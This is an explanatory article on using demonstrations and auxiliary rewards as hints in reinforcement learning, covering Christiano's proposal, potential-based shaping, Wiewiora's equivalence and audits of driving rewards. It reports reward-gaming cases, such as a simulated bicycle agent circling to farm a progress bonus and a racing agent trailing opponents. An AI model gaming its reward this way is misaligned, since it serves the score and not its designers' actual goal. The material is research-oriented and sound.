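# Demonstrations and side information as hints in reinforcement learning

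## Reward, trial and error, and what a hint is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. During training, a reward function scores the agent's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

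Trial and error can only strengthen behaviour that the agent happens to try. Where success takes a long run of correct actions, an untrained agent may never stumble on it, so the algorithm has nothing to strengthen. Some designers respond by rewriting the reward function so that it rewards progress as well as success. Others keep the reward function and supply a hint, which is information that helps an agent find high-reward behaviour without changing what counts as high reward. A hint can be a recording of an expert at work, advice, a partial solution, an easier starting point, or an extra reward that the designer later withdraws. The two responses are easy to confuse because the same recording or extra reward can serve either purpose.

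### How reward trains a policy

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which usually gives every available action some probability. One complete attempt at the task by the current policy is a rollout. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises

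V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ].

Here π is the policy, s₀ is the starting state, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. E is the average over all rollouts the policy could produce, weighted by their probability, so the whole expression is the expected total reward. A policy is optimal if it maximizes this expression, and more than one policy may do so.

The objective is the quantity that training maximises. In the simplest case, it is the expected total reward. If a designer adds a bonus or a penalty, the objective becomes the expected total reward plus that term.

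Learning algorithms use reward in two main ways. A policy-gradient method runs the policy, adds up the reward in each rollout, and makes the actions in higher-scoring rollouts more probable. A value-based method estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one. Both methods depend on differences in reward, because if every rollout earns the same total, the data provide no basis for preferring one action over another.

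Basic policy-gradient methods are also on-policy, which means they learn from the current policy's own attempts. Many value-based methods are off-policy and can learn from other attempts, such as those made by an older version of the policy or by a person. An off-policy method can therefore make fairly direct use of a demonstration, which is a record of someone or something performing the task, but an on-policy method cannot.

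### A lock with ten choices

For example, a lock might require ten choices in a row, each among four options, and open only if all ten are correct. The reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy picks each option with probability 1/4, so it succeeds on average once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 attempts. At one attempt per second, that is about twelve days per success. Even after 1,048,576 attempts, there is a 37 percent chance that the lock has never opened.

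This reward is sparse, meaning it is the same for nearly all behaviour, so random trial and error rarely finds a difference to learn from. An attempt with nine correct choices scores 0, as does an attempt with none. Each failure does rule out one code, but even an agent that kept a list of failed codes and never repeated one would need about 524,000 attempts on average, and standard learning algorithms keep no such list.

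Success remains rare even after the first one. Suppose a policy-gradient update after that success raises the probability of each correct option from 0.25 to 0.30. The agent now opens the lock with probability 0.3^10, or about once in 169,000 attempts. Most of the waiting comes at the start, because the rate rises to once in 1,024 attempts when the probability per choice reaches 0.5, and to better than one in three at 0.9.

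A simple value-based method has a similar problem. The first success changes only the estimate for the tenth choice. To pass some of that credit back to the ninth, the agent must get the first nine choices right again, which random play does once in 262,144 attempts. Storing and replaying the successful attempt avoids most of this wait, but the agent must still succeed once first.

A small amount of outside information greatly shortens the search. If someone reveals the first five choices, finding the other five takes 4^5 = 1,024 attempts on average, which cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about a thousand. The reward is still 1 for opening the lock and 0 for anything else.

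### Christiano's proposal

"Thoughts on reward engineering", an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), discusses sparse reward. It is part of *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of essays about training AI systems with the help of a more capable overseer, and Shah (2019) summarised it in *Alignment Newsletter #43* on 29 January 2019. Christiano imagines an overseer who has to specify a reward for an agent's action, and works through six problems that he regards as the relatively straightforward part of that job. The fifth is sparse reward, which he illustrates with an agent that has to write an email, where almost every possible string of characters is nonsense and all the nonsense is equally bad.

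One remedy is to make the reward easier to earn, so that a "trail of breadcrumbs" leads towards good behaviour. Christiano thinks the basic idea important but does not want designers to implement it by changing the reward function. He would take the problem statement as given and treat the extra reward as a hint. Early in training the algorithm might mostly optimise the hint. As training proceeds, the designer anneals towards the actual reward, which means reducing the hint's influence to zero. One simple way to write this is

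objective = E[ (1 − β) · R + β · H ],

where R is the total of the actual reward over a rollout, H is the total of the proxy reward (a substitute that is easier to earn or to compute), and β falls from somewhere near 1 to exactly 0.

The proxy rewards Christiano has in mind are standard techniques. They include partial credit for behaviour that looks promising, careful reward shaping, and discount rates set artificially high, so that later rewards count for less than they should. Designers also adjust rewards so that small successes affect learning even though they do not matter in themselves. Christiano puts demonstrations in the same category, and he would have designers use them as "side information to help achieve high reward" without changing the reward function.

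His sixth problem is complexity. A reward function that captured everything the overseer cares about might be slow to compute or need a human judgement for every case, which makes it tempting to use a proxy that is easier to evaluate. As before, Christiano's answer is to give the learner the proxy as a hint and optimise the real reward, here evaluating it on only some of the attempts. He calls this semi-supervised reinforcement learning. If one evaluation takes ten times as long as one attempt, scoring every attempt multiplies the total time by eleven, whereas scoring one attempt in ten only doubles it.

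Shah has doubts about this last part. He worries that a few evaluations may not contain enough information to narrow down the true reward, in which case the scheme would need something more even conceptually. The worry seems fair, but it applies much more to complex rewards than to sparse ones. Although the lock's reward takes almost no computation, the agent has yet to make an attempt that receives a different reward.

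Christiano's proposal is a way of setting up the problem, and he qualifies it by saying that changing the reward is the wrong implementation "at least conceptually". He offers no experiment to support the proposal, and he has no algorithm that can take in any kind of side information and work out how to use it, though he hopes researchers will design one in the long run.

### Three senses of "unchanged"

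A designer who claims that a hint "changes nothing" could mean that the final objective is the same as it would have been without the hint, that the same policies are still optimal, or that the agent ends up with the same policy. The lock example shows how much these three claims can differ.

Suppose the designer has a written record of the code with a mistake in the seventh choice, and gives the agent a permanent bonus b for every choice that matches the record. Opening the lock matches nine entries and earns 1 + 9b. Copying the record exactly earns 10b but leaves the lock shut.

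| Bonus per matching choice | Opening the lock | Copying the faulty record | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | open the lock |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | open the lock |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | copy the mistake |

Both bonuses change the objective, but only the bonus of 2 changes the optimal policy. The bonus of 0.2 can still affect the result of training, because training often stops short of an optimum and the altered objective can rank imperfect policies differently. A policy that opens the lock half the time and chooses at random otherwise averages 0.5 in actual reward, and 1.65 with the bonus of 0.2 per match. A policy that always copies the faulty record averages 0 in actual reward and 2.0 with the bonus. Training on the altered objective therefore favours the second policy, which never opens the lock, over the first.

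Designers can do better with potential-based shaping, an extra reward equal to the change in a score that the designer assigns to states, which keeps the optimal policies the same by construction. They can also anneal the bonus to zero, which restores the original objective by the end of training. But the agent may still not learn the policy the designer wanted. If it has learned to copy the faulty record and has stopped trying alternatives by the time the bonus reaches zero, every rollout earns 0, and the algorithm has no more reward signal to learn from than it had at the start.

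The only thing a useful hint must change is the policy the agent learns, at least within a limited training budget. If the agent has 10,000 attempts at the lock and no help, it has slightly less than a 1 percent chance of ever opening it. If it is given the first five choices, the chance that it never opens the lock is about 1 in 17,500. With unlimited attempts and enough exploration, agents with and without the hint might learn the same policy, and the hint would only have saved time.

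Even then, a hint can affect which policy the agent learns, because more than one policy can be optimal. If two codes open the lock, an agent that starts from a demonstration of one will probably keep using it, although the other earns the same reward. The demonstration influences this choice without changing the objective or the set of optimal policies. This assumes that the designer wants the lock open and values the demonstration only as a means to that end. If imitation is itself a goal, the demonstration helps define success and is more than a hint.

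### Where a hint can enter

A hint can reach the agent at any of these points:

- The starting policy: before reinforcement learning begins, the designer trains the policy to predict a demonstrator's actions, which is called behaviour cloning.
- The training data: the designer mixes recorded successes with the agent's own attempts.
- The starting states: some rollouts begin with part of the task already complete, such as a lock with nine correct choices entered.
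- The choice of actions: an adviser suggests or overrides some of the agent's actions during training.
- The input: the agent observes something extra, such as the first half of the code.
- A temporary reward: the designer pays for partial progress and withdraws the payment as training proceeds.

Large training runs have combined several of these. According to Shah, OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, overcame the difficulty of random exploration with reward shaping and random variation in the conditions of play. For AlphaStar, a system for the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind first trained a set of agents on human games to mimic the players, then improved them by reinforcement learning as they played one another. Some agents received extra rewards for exploring particular strategies, such as building a certain type of unit.

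DeepMind also kept a penalty in place throughout AlphaStar's training so that the agents would keep trying human-like behaviour some of the time. This penalty was part of the objective that training maximised, whereas the earlier imitation of human play supplied a starting policy and did not itself change that objective.

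## The argument for keeping hints out of the reward function

Christiano's proposal to treat extra rewards and demonstrations as hints is close to a rule in the field's standard textbook. In the book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". For example, they say a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre. If it were rewarded for captures, it might find a way to take pieces even if that meant losing the game.

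The size of the capture reward matters, as it did with the bonus on the lock. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and each capture 0.2, a loss after fourteen captures scores higher than a quick win with two. Even a capture reward too small to cause this gives the program a reason to prolong a game it is winning so it can take more pieces, at some risk of losing.

Sutton and Barto would put the knowledge that captures are useful in the agent's initial policy or its initial value function, which is its starting estimate of how much reward will follow each state. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on reward design, Knox quotes similar advice from Russell and Norvig's textbook and shortens it to "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

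### The steps of the argument

The case for the rule has four premises:

1. The reward function states what the designer wants.
2. A hint is a guess about how to get it, and the guess may be wrong.
3. Training makes an agent better at earning whatever the objective pays for, including a guess if the designer has put one there.
4. A hint can speed up learning without any payment attached.

If all four hold, a designer can supply guesses outside the reward function and avoid the risk that the agent will neglect the goal to pursue a guess.

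The reward specifies the goal partly by definition. Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent's knowledge is separate from the task. An agent may know exactly how its reward works and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. A hint adds to the agent's knowledge without changing the task.

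Knox gives a simple example of why it is riskier to put guesses about how to reach a goal in the reward function than the goal itself. An agent has to reach a goal cell on a grid as quickly as possible. The designer could penalise it by 1 for every step until it arrives, or only for steps that do not lead towards the goal. While the designer's map is right, both penalties favour the same routes. If someone moves the goal, or the designer was mistaken about which steps lead there, only the penalty on every step still describes the task.

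The premise about training holds because the algorithms receive a total reward, with no record of which part was the goal and which part was advice. In a well-known case, an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles to collect a bonus for progress.

A value function illustrates the last premise. Suppose the designer of a chess program believes that a certain position, where the program can win a queen, is worth 0.8 on a scale from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win, but the position is a trap that always loses. If the 0.8 is only a starting estimate, and each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual result, it turns negative after six visits and reaches −0.78 after twenty. If the designer instead adds a bonus of 0.8 to the reward for reaching the position, every visit yields −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, and the estimate settles there. The program will then choose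 the trap over a quiet position that it draws three times in four and otherwise loses, which is worth −0.25. Experience can't correct a mistaken bonus the way it corrects a mistaken estimate, because the bonus is part of the reward the program is learning to maximize.

A starting estimate can also do harm. If the designer wrongly rated a good position at −0.8, the program might avoid that position and never correct the estimate. The argument is therefore only that the program can correct a wrong guess kept outside the reward if it explores enough. It doesn't settle whether a hint helps as much outside the reward as inside it.

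### Agents that do better with a different reward

The argument is most comfortable with an agent that will eventually find the best policy for its reward. Real agents have limited memory, planning and time, and some of them do better by the designer's own measure if they train on something else. Barto himself helped to establish this. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the designer's measure of success from the reward that the agent learns from. They called the measure fitness, because they were modelling evolution, and defined the optimal reward function as

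r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ],

where h is the agent's whole history of learning with reward r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. A reward that simply pays for fitness is one of the candidates for r. The best candidate therefore can't do worse than it, and the open question is whether it does better.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range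 around it helped. Some other functions rewarded the absence of thirst so highly that the agent drank plenty and ate too little.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives figures for an agent with a poor memory. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see the worm only when standing on it, and has no record of which corridors it has checked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

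One version of the bird received reward only for worms. Another also received a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action in that place, so the bonus was largest for actions it had not taken there for a long time. Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights that led to the most worms and arrived at 0.147 for a worm and 0.989 for the bonus. They then averaged each version's results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

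| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Reward for worms only | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Reward for worms plus the bonus | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Agent that can track where it has looked, reward for worms only | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird that trained on the designer's exact goal did far worse than one acting at random, probably because it kept returning to a place where it had once found food, which its model of the world still rated as the best place to look. With the bonus, the bird moved on to the next corridor and reached about 65 percent of the rate of the agent with the better memory, even though the bonus for an action neglected for a hundred steps was more than six times the reward for a worm.

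This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent should always train on the designer's goal. Gradually withdrawing the bonus would probably not resolve it, because the bird would still have no record of where it had looked.

The experiment still depends on keeping the goal separate from the guess. Sorg and colleagues scored every candidate reward by the number of worms eaten. Without a statement of the goal that contained no guesses, they could not have discovered that the bonus helped or how much weight to give it. So the result is stronger evidence against the textbook rule of training the agent on the goal alone than against writing the goal down separately.

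The gain also depends on the agent's particular limitation. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. At intermediate planning depths the bonus helped a good deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. At a depth of eight steps, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no bonus could improve on the plain reward. A designer who tunes a reward to a weak agent may therefore have to retune it whenever the agent improves. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the agent's reward during its lifetime, which could take over some of that retuning.

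### The written reward as evidence

Designers also write rewards that don't match their goals. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, trains it to maximise the total, and finds that it gets no better at escaping. Any run that ends in escape has a total of 1, however long it takes, so a robot that eventually wanders out already gets the highest possible total. The designer wanted a fast escape, but the reward didn't depend on speed. Subtracting 1 at every step fixes this by correcting the goal, though it looks much like adding a hint.

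*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes a subtler case. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained on a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. The designers still had to choose a scoring rule that a computer could apply, even though this reward seems to state the goal perfectly, because rule sets for Go disagree about a few rare final positions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, build a method on the gap between what designers write and what they want. They treat the written reward as an observation about the true one, made by a designer who had a particular training environment in mind. In simplified form,

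P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( k · V ),

where V is the true reward that an agent would collect in the training environment by optimising the written reward, and k is larger for designers who choose well. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability for each possible true reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer was thinking of grass and dirt, and which later encounters lava. Taken literally, the designer's reward might give the robot no reason to avoid the lava. But the training environment contained no lava, so the designer could have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous. The robot should therefore stay uncertain about lava, and if it plans cautiously, it will go round it.

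On this view, the learner does not have the problem statement that Christiano would take as given. It has only evidence about that statement, and a written reward is one piece of evidence among others. This weakens the argument's opening premise. A designer who discovers that the written reward was wrong should change it, so a rule against ever changing the reward would be a bad one.

I think the distinction between goals and guesses survives, though, and a learner that has to infer the goal has more use for it.

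Suppose the written reward for a chess program includes 0.05 per capture. The learner has to consider whether the designer values captures for their own sake or added this bonus because it helped the test program win. If the program played well in testing, both explanations fit, and a cautious learner might give up some wins in case the designer does value captures. This ambiguity would not arise if the designer had supplied the advice about captures separately and labelled it as a hint.

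### Shaped rewards that worked

Several well-known systems broke the textbook rule and succeeded. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, on a weighted sum of signals from the game. According to passages Mathewson quotes from OpenAI's paper, people who knew Dota well chose the signals and weights at the start of the project and adjusted them only a handful of times afterwards. An agent that OpenAI trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly and partly stalled midway, while the agents with shaped rewards improved smoothly.

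A tenfold difference can decide whether a project is affordable, so this is good evidence that putting hints in the reward function can help. It is much weaker evidence that designers have to put them there, because OpenAI compared an agent rewarded for following the hints with an agent that didn't have them. To test whether a hint can help outside the reward function, OpenAI would have needed a third agent with the same knowledge in another form, such as a starting policy trained on human games.

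AlphaGo's policy got a hint from human players by first learning to imitate them, while its reward still depended only on winning and losing. But AlphaGo could also search ahead through possible moves, which is far harder in a real-time game with hidden information, so its success does not show that OpenAI could have done without reward shaping.

Sony AI's racing agent, which beat champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo, is a more mixed case. It received rewards for progress around the track and penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction. The progress reward gave it useful feedback early in training. But against a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow the other car, because it could make plenty of progress that way without risking a collision. Sony's team then added a reward for passing.

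The agent had learned to do what was rewarded, and the designers could see that it had failed because they judged it by whether it won races. The reward for progress was a guess about how to win, and the reward for passing was a second guess added to fix the first. Sony also wanted the agent to respect racing's loosely defined rules of sportsmanship, so a penalty for unsporting driving may have expressed part of the goal itself. Once all these terms are added together, it is hard to tell which express the goal and which are guesses about how to reach it.

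Both teams also had a simulator and an obvious test of success. They could run many games or races, see who won, and revise the reward if something looked wrong. A designer without such a test is less likely to notice that an agent is collecting a bonus but failing at the intended task.

### Misdesigned rewards for driving

Autonomous driving has no single final score, and its published reward functions look considerably worse. Knox describes an audit, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, that he and four colleagues published in 2023. They reviewed 19 papers and worked out the complete reward functions for ten. For nine of those ten, they had to write to the researchers for missing details.

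Their main test compares a car that never leaves its parking space with a car that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the car that crashes a higher total reward. For example, if each stretch of road driven well adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that crashes after four good stretches scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

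A reward function can pass the test and still not be sensible. The one in Isele and colleagues (2018) passes, and it gives +1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, a policy that crashes once in every eleven attempts averages 0, the same as not moving.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, such as rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane or staying far from other vehicles. The audit covered eight of these in full. None of the eight described its shaping separately from its true reward or used a recognised method for keeping the optimal policy unchanged, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

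The audit is limited evidence for the argument because it compared totals on paper and did not show that the trained cars crashed. It also did not show that hints alone caused the bad rankings, since a reward function with too low a crash penalty would fail the same test even without hints. Still, it gives reason to doubt that experts' guesses are reliable enough to include in the reward function.

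Booth and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested experts more directly, using Singh and colleagues' grid of food and water. Knox reports that 92 percent of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error, training an agent, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the reward. On the grid, the reward that worked best for one learning algorithm, or one setting of it, was often not the best for another. Rankings of the rewards in different settings showed little or no correlation. This is a difficulty with the optimal reward problem, because a reward that makes up for one agent's weaknesses may be a poor reward for another agent.

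The experts also wrote their own rewards, and 68 percent of the experts overfitted, tuning the reward too closely to the agent they were testing. One participant first tried a reward that led to an average score of 138,092 with one algorithm, then settled on another that led to a score of 1,031 with the same algorithm. When Booth and colleagues moved the food and water from 5 steps apart to 15, the optimal policies for 53 percent of the submitted rewards no longer did the task well.

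Most participants, 83 percent, had simply ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst by how desirable they seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Because rewards add up over time, an agent can do well under this scheme by standing by the water, collecting 0.3 on most steps and never eating. If thirst returns after about ten steps, as in the original experiment, an agent that walks 15 steps to food will usually spend part of the walk at −1 per step.

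Knox advises first writing a reward function without shaping, checking that it ranks outcomes correctly, and then adding shaping as a separate function if the agent needs it. The designer can then plot both the true total and the shaped total during training. If the shaped total keeps rising while the true total stalls or falls, the agent is getting better at collecting the shaping reward but not at the task. Three of the eight driving papers with shaping reported their results as total reward and had no separate true reward, so their measure of success included reward from the hints.

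## Auxiliary rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some extra rewards are safe to add to a reward function because their form guarantees that the best policies remain best. The standard example of an extra reward without this guarantee led an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in circles.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent the task of keeping a bicycle upright, then the harder task of also riding it to a goal. The agent could learn to balance without a hint. Randløv (1998) describes an agent learning to do this in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The agent received the bicycle's lean, how it was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each time step it chose how hard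 to turn the handlebars and how to shift its weight. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In one run, none of the first 151 attempts went further than seven metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

Falling is an easy signal to learn from, because a beginner falls often and some falls come later than others. But an agent that can only balance may ride for a very long time before it reaches a distant goal by accident, so it makes sense to add a bonus for progress. With such a bonus, the agent learned to ride in a loop. It received the bonus on the part of each lap that brought it nearer the goal and no penalty for riding away again, so it could keep collecting rewards without ever arriving.

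DeepMind (2020) lists poorly designed reward shaping as one source of misspecified rewards. The bicycle's bonus was flawed because the agent could earn it repeatedly for the same stretch of ground.

### The theorem

The remedy is to charge the agent for losing progress as well as paying it for gaining progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave the general form. The designer assigns every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for each move from s to s′:

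F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81, and at γ = 1 there is no discounting. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

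Suppose an agent goes round a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the extra reward from one lap starting at A.

| Extra reward for each move | Lap total at γ = 1 | Lap total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each upward move, 0 for the move back down | 2 | 1.9 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 0.28 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 0 |

The bonus for upward moves has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward, because the agent gains on every lap. Without discounting, the potential-based reward totals 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 per lap. At γ = 0.9, the three moves give 0.9, 0.8 and −2, which total 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0 after discounting. The middle row shows the result if a designer leaves γ out of the formula. The positive rewards come before the negative one, so discounting shrinks the negative one more, and an agent that circles forever collects about 1.03.

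The proof uses the same cancellation. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the path. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to nothing as N grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). Writing V_π(s) for the expected total reward of policy π from state s, and V′_π(s) for the same total with the extra reward included, we get

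V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s), for every policy π.

The agent's behaviour can't change the state it starts from, so the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount. For instance, an agent that starts at state B in the loop receives −1 in extra reward whether it circles forever or stands still forever.

This equation keeps all policies in the same order, including the imperfect ones that an agent passes through in training. The small bonus on the ten-choice lock did not, since a policy that never opened the lock scored higher than one that opened it half the time. If the designer instead uses twice the number of matches with the faulty record as a potential, and resets it to 0 when the attempt ends, opening the lock earns a total of 1 and copying the faulty record earns 0, the same as without the hint. With the plain bonus of 2 per match, these totals were 19 and 20.

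Ng and colleagues also show that the form is necessary to guarantee safety in every task. Unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of extra reward can lead to a worse policy in some tasks. (The exception is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, which is always harmless.) Suppose there are two routes from one state to another, and an extra reward adds 0.5 on the first route and nothing on the second. Without discounting, no potential could produce that pattern, because the difference between the two states' scores is the same whichever route the agent takes. If the true reward favours the second route by 0.3, the extra reward makes the first route look better by 0.2. With a different true reward, the same bonus might do no harm.

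### A reward that works as a starting guess

As discussed in the previous section, experience can correct a mistaken starting estimate but not a mistaken bonus. Potential-based shaping takes the form of a bonus, but Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it acts as a starting estimate for an important class of learners.

His proof concerns Q-learning, a value-based method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for the future reward of each action a in each state s. After each move, the learner compares its old estimate with the reward r it has just received plus its best estimate for the next state. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with a learner that receives none but whose starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Their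 errors on the same move are

with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

with the higher start: r + γ[Φ(s′) + max Q(s′, ·)] − [Φ(s) + Q(s, a)].

These quantities are equal, so both learners make the same correction and their estimates still differ by exactly Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later move. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on how the estimates for different actions compare, including the rule of taking the action with the highest estimate except for an occasional random one. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore choose their next action with the same probabilities. Wiewiora says the result extends to other methods in the same family, including Sarsa, the algorithm used for the bicycle.

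In the chess example, a plain bonus of 0.8 made a losing position permanently too attractive. If the 0.8 is a potential instead, the program gains 0.8 on entering the position and loses it by the end of the game, so entering the position is still worth −1. A guess placed in the reward function can therefore still be a hint, if its form leaves the objective's ranking of policies unchanged.

The equivalence also suggests that the most helpful potential Φ(s) is the highest expected reward that any policy can get from s. The starting estimates are then already right for the best action in each state, and the learner only has to find out which actions are worse. On the lock, this potential is 1 while every choice so far is correct and 0 after a mistake, so a wrong choice brings an immediate reward of −1. A Q-learner that starts with all its estimates at 0 and always takes the action with the highest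 estimate can make each of the 30 possible mistakes only once, so it opens the lock by its thirty-first attempt at the latest. Random play takes about a million attempts on average.

However, the designer must know the code to write this potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) describes this choice as circular for a single task, since it requires the optimal solution to help find the optimal solution. Its method instead takes the potential from the learner's current estimates. This removes the need for outside knowledge, but the potential then changes during training.

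### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem concerns only which policies are best, and a bad potential can make learning slower than no potential at all. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that the time an agent takes to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its starting estimates are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries something else when an action turns out worse than estimated.

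Suppose a potential assigns −0.8 to a winning chess position and 0 to a quiet alternative. A program that usually takes the better-looking move will avoid the winning position. If it plays a random move one time in ten and has 30 legal moves, it enters the position about once in 300 opportunities. If each visit moves its estimate of the position's value a tenth of the way towards the true value of 1, the estimate becomes positive after six visits, or about 1,800 opportunities. If training stops before then, the program will still prefer the worse move, even though the potential never changed the optimal policy.

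Some learners get no help from even a good potential. A basic policy-gradient method compares only the total rewards of whole rollouts, and if they all start in the same state, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every total. On the lock, all failed attempts would still score the same. The potential helps only a learner that uses the rewards or estimates along the way to judge individual actions, as Q-learning does. This is a serious limitation for a hint meant to solve sparse reward, and it follows from the same cancellation that makes the hint safe.

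When an attempt stops after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best. Suppose a chess program's potential is 0.2 for each piece it is ahead, with a win worth 1, a loss worth −1 and no discounting. If the final position keeps its potential, a loss while six pieces ahead totals −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 and a win while six pieces behind totals 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the program would score higher with that loss than with that win. Setting the potential to 0 whenever a game ends removes the problem, because the auxiliary reward on the last move then cancels the total from earlier moves.

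The same point explains why a penalty of 1 per step changed the maze robot's goal, as the designer wanted. At γ = 0.9, a constant potential of 10 throughout the maze also gives a penalty of 10 − 9 = 1 per step. But the final move out of the maze, where the potential drops to 0, has a penalty of 10, so the discounted total is −10 no matter when the robot escapes. The ordinary step penalty doesn't include this larger final penalty, so the robot loses less reward by leaving early.

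Most current agents use neural networks instead of tables. The theorem still holds because it concerns the rewards, whatever the agent uses to learn, but Wiewiora's equivalence is harder to preserve. A designer can't directly write a starting value for each state into a network, and correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly when the states are discrete, and suggests that shaping may still help when they are continuous. The designer can keep the equivalence by defining the estimate as Φ(s) plus the network's output, with Φ held fixed. The terms in the two error formulas then match as they did for the table.

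Ordinary engineering steps can also stop the auxiliary rewards from cancelling. Some training programs limit every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to keep learning stable. In the three-state loop without discounting, this turns rewards of 1, 1 and −2 into 1, 1 and −1, so the agent again gains 1 on each lap. A potential that changes during training causes a related problem. If a state's potential rises from 1 to 3 while the agent is there, the agent receives 1 for arriving and loses 3 for leaving. The terms cancel only if these two amounts are equal.

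*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward or the guidance during training. The established guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged covers a fixed potential, and the paper examines when it still holds under common features of modern training, such as replaying stored experience and rescaling rewards. It is still unresolved how quickly the guidance can change without making the learner unstable. Designers have also tried to turn arbitrary advice about actions into potentials, but this can lose the guarantee altogether.

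### Proxy rewards that fade away

Annealing restores the true objective only at the end of training, so the proxy can change which policy is best earlier on. This allows proxies that cannot be expressed with a potential, and it gives a policy-gradient method a learning signal. On the lock, a temporary reward for matches with the record lets the algorithm distinguish a failed attempt with six matches from one with three.

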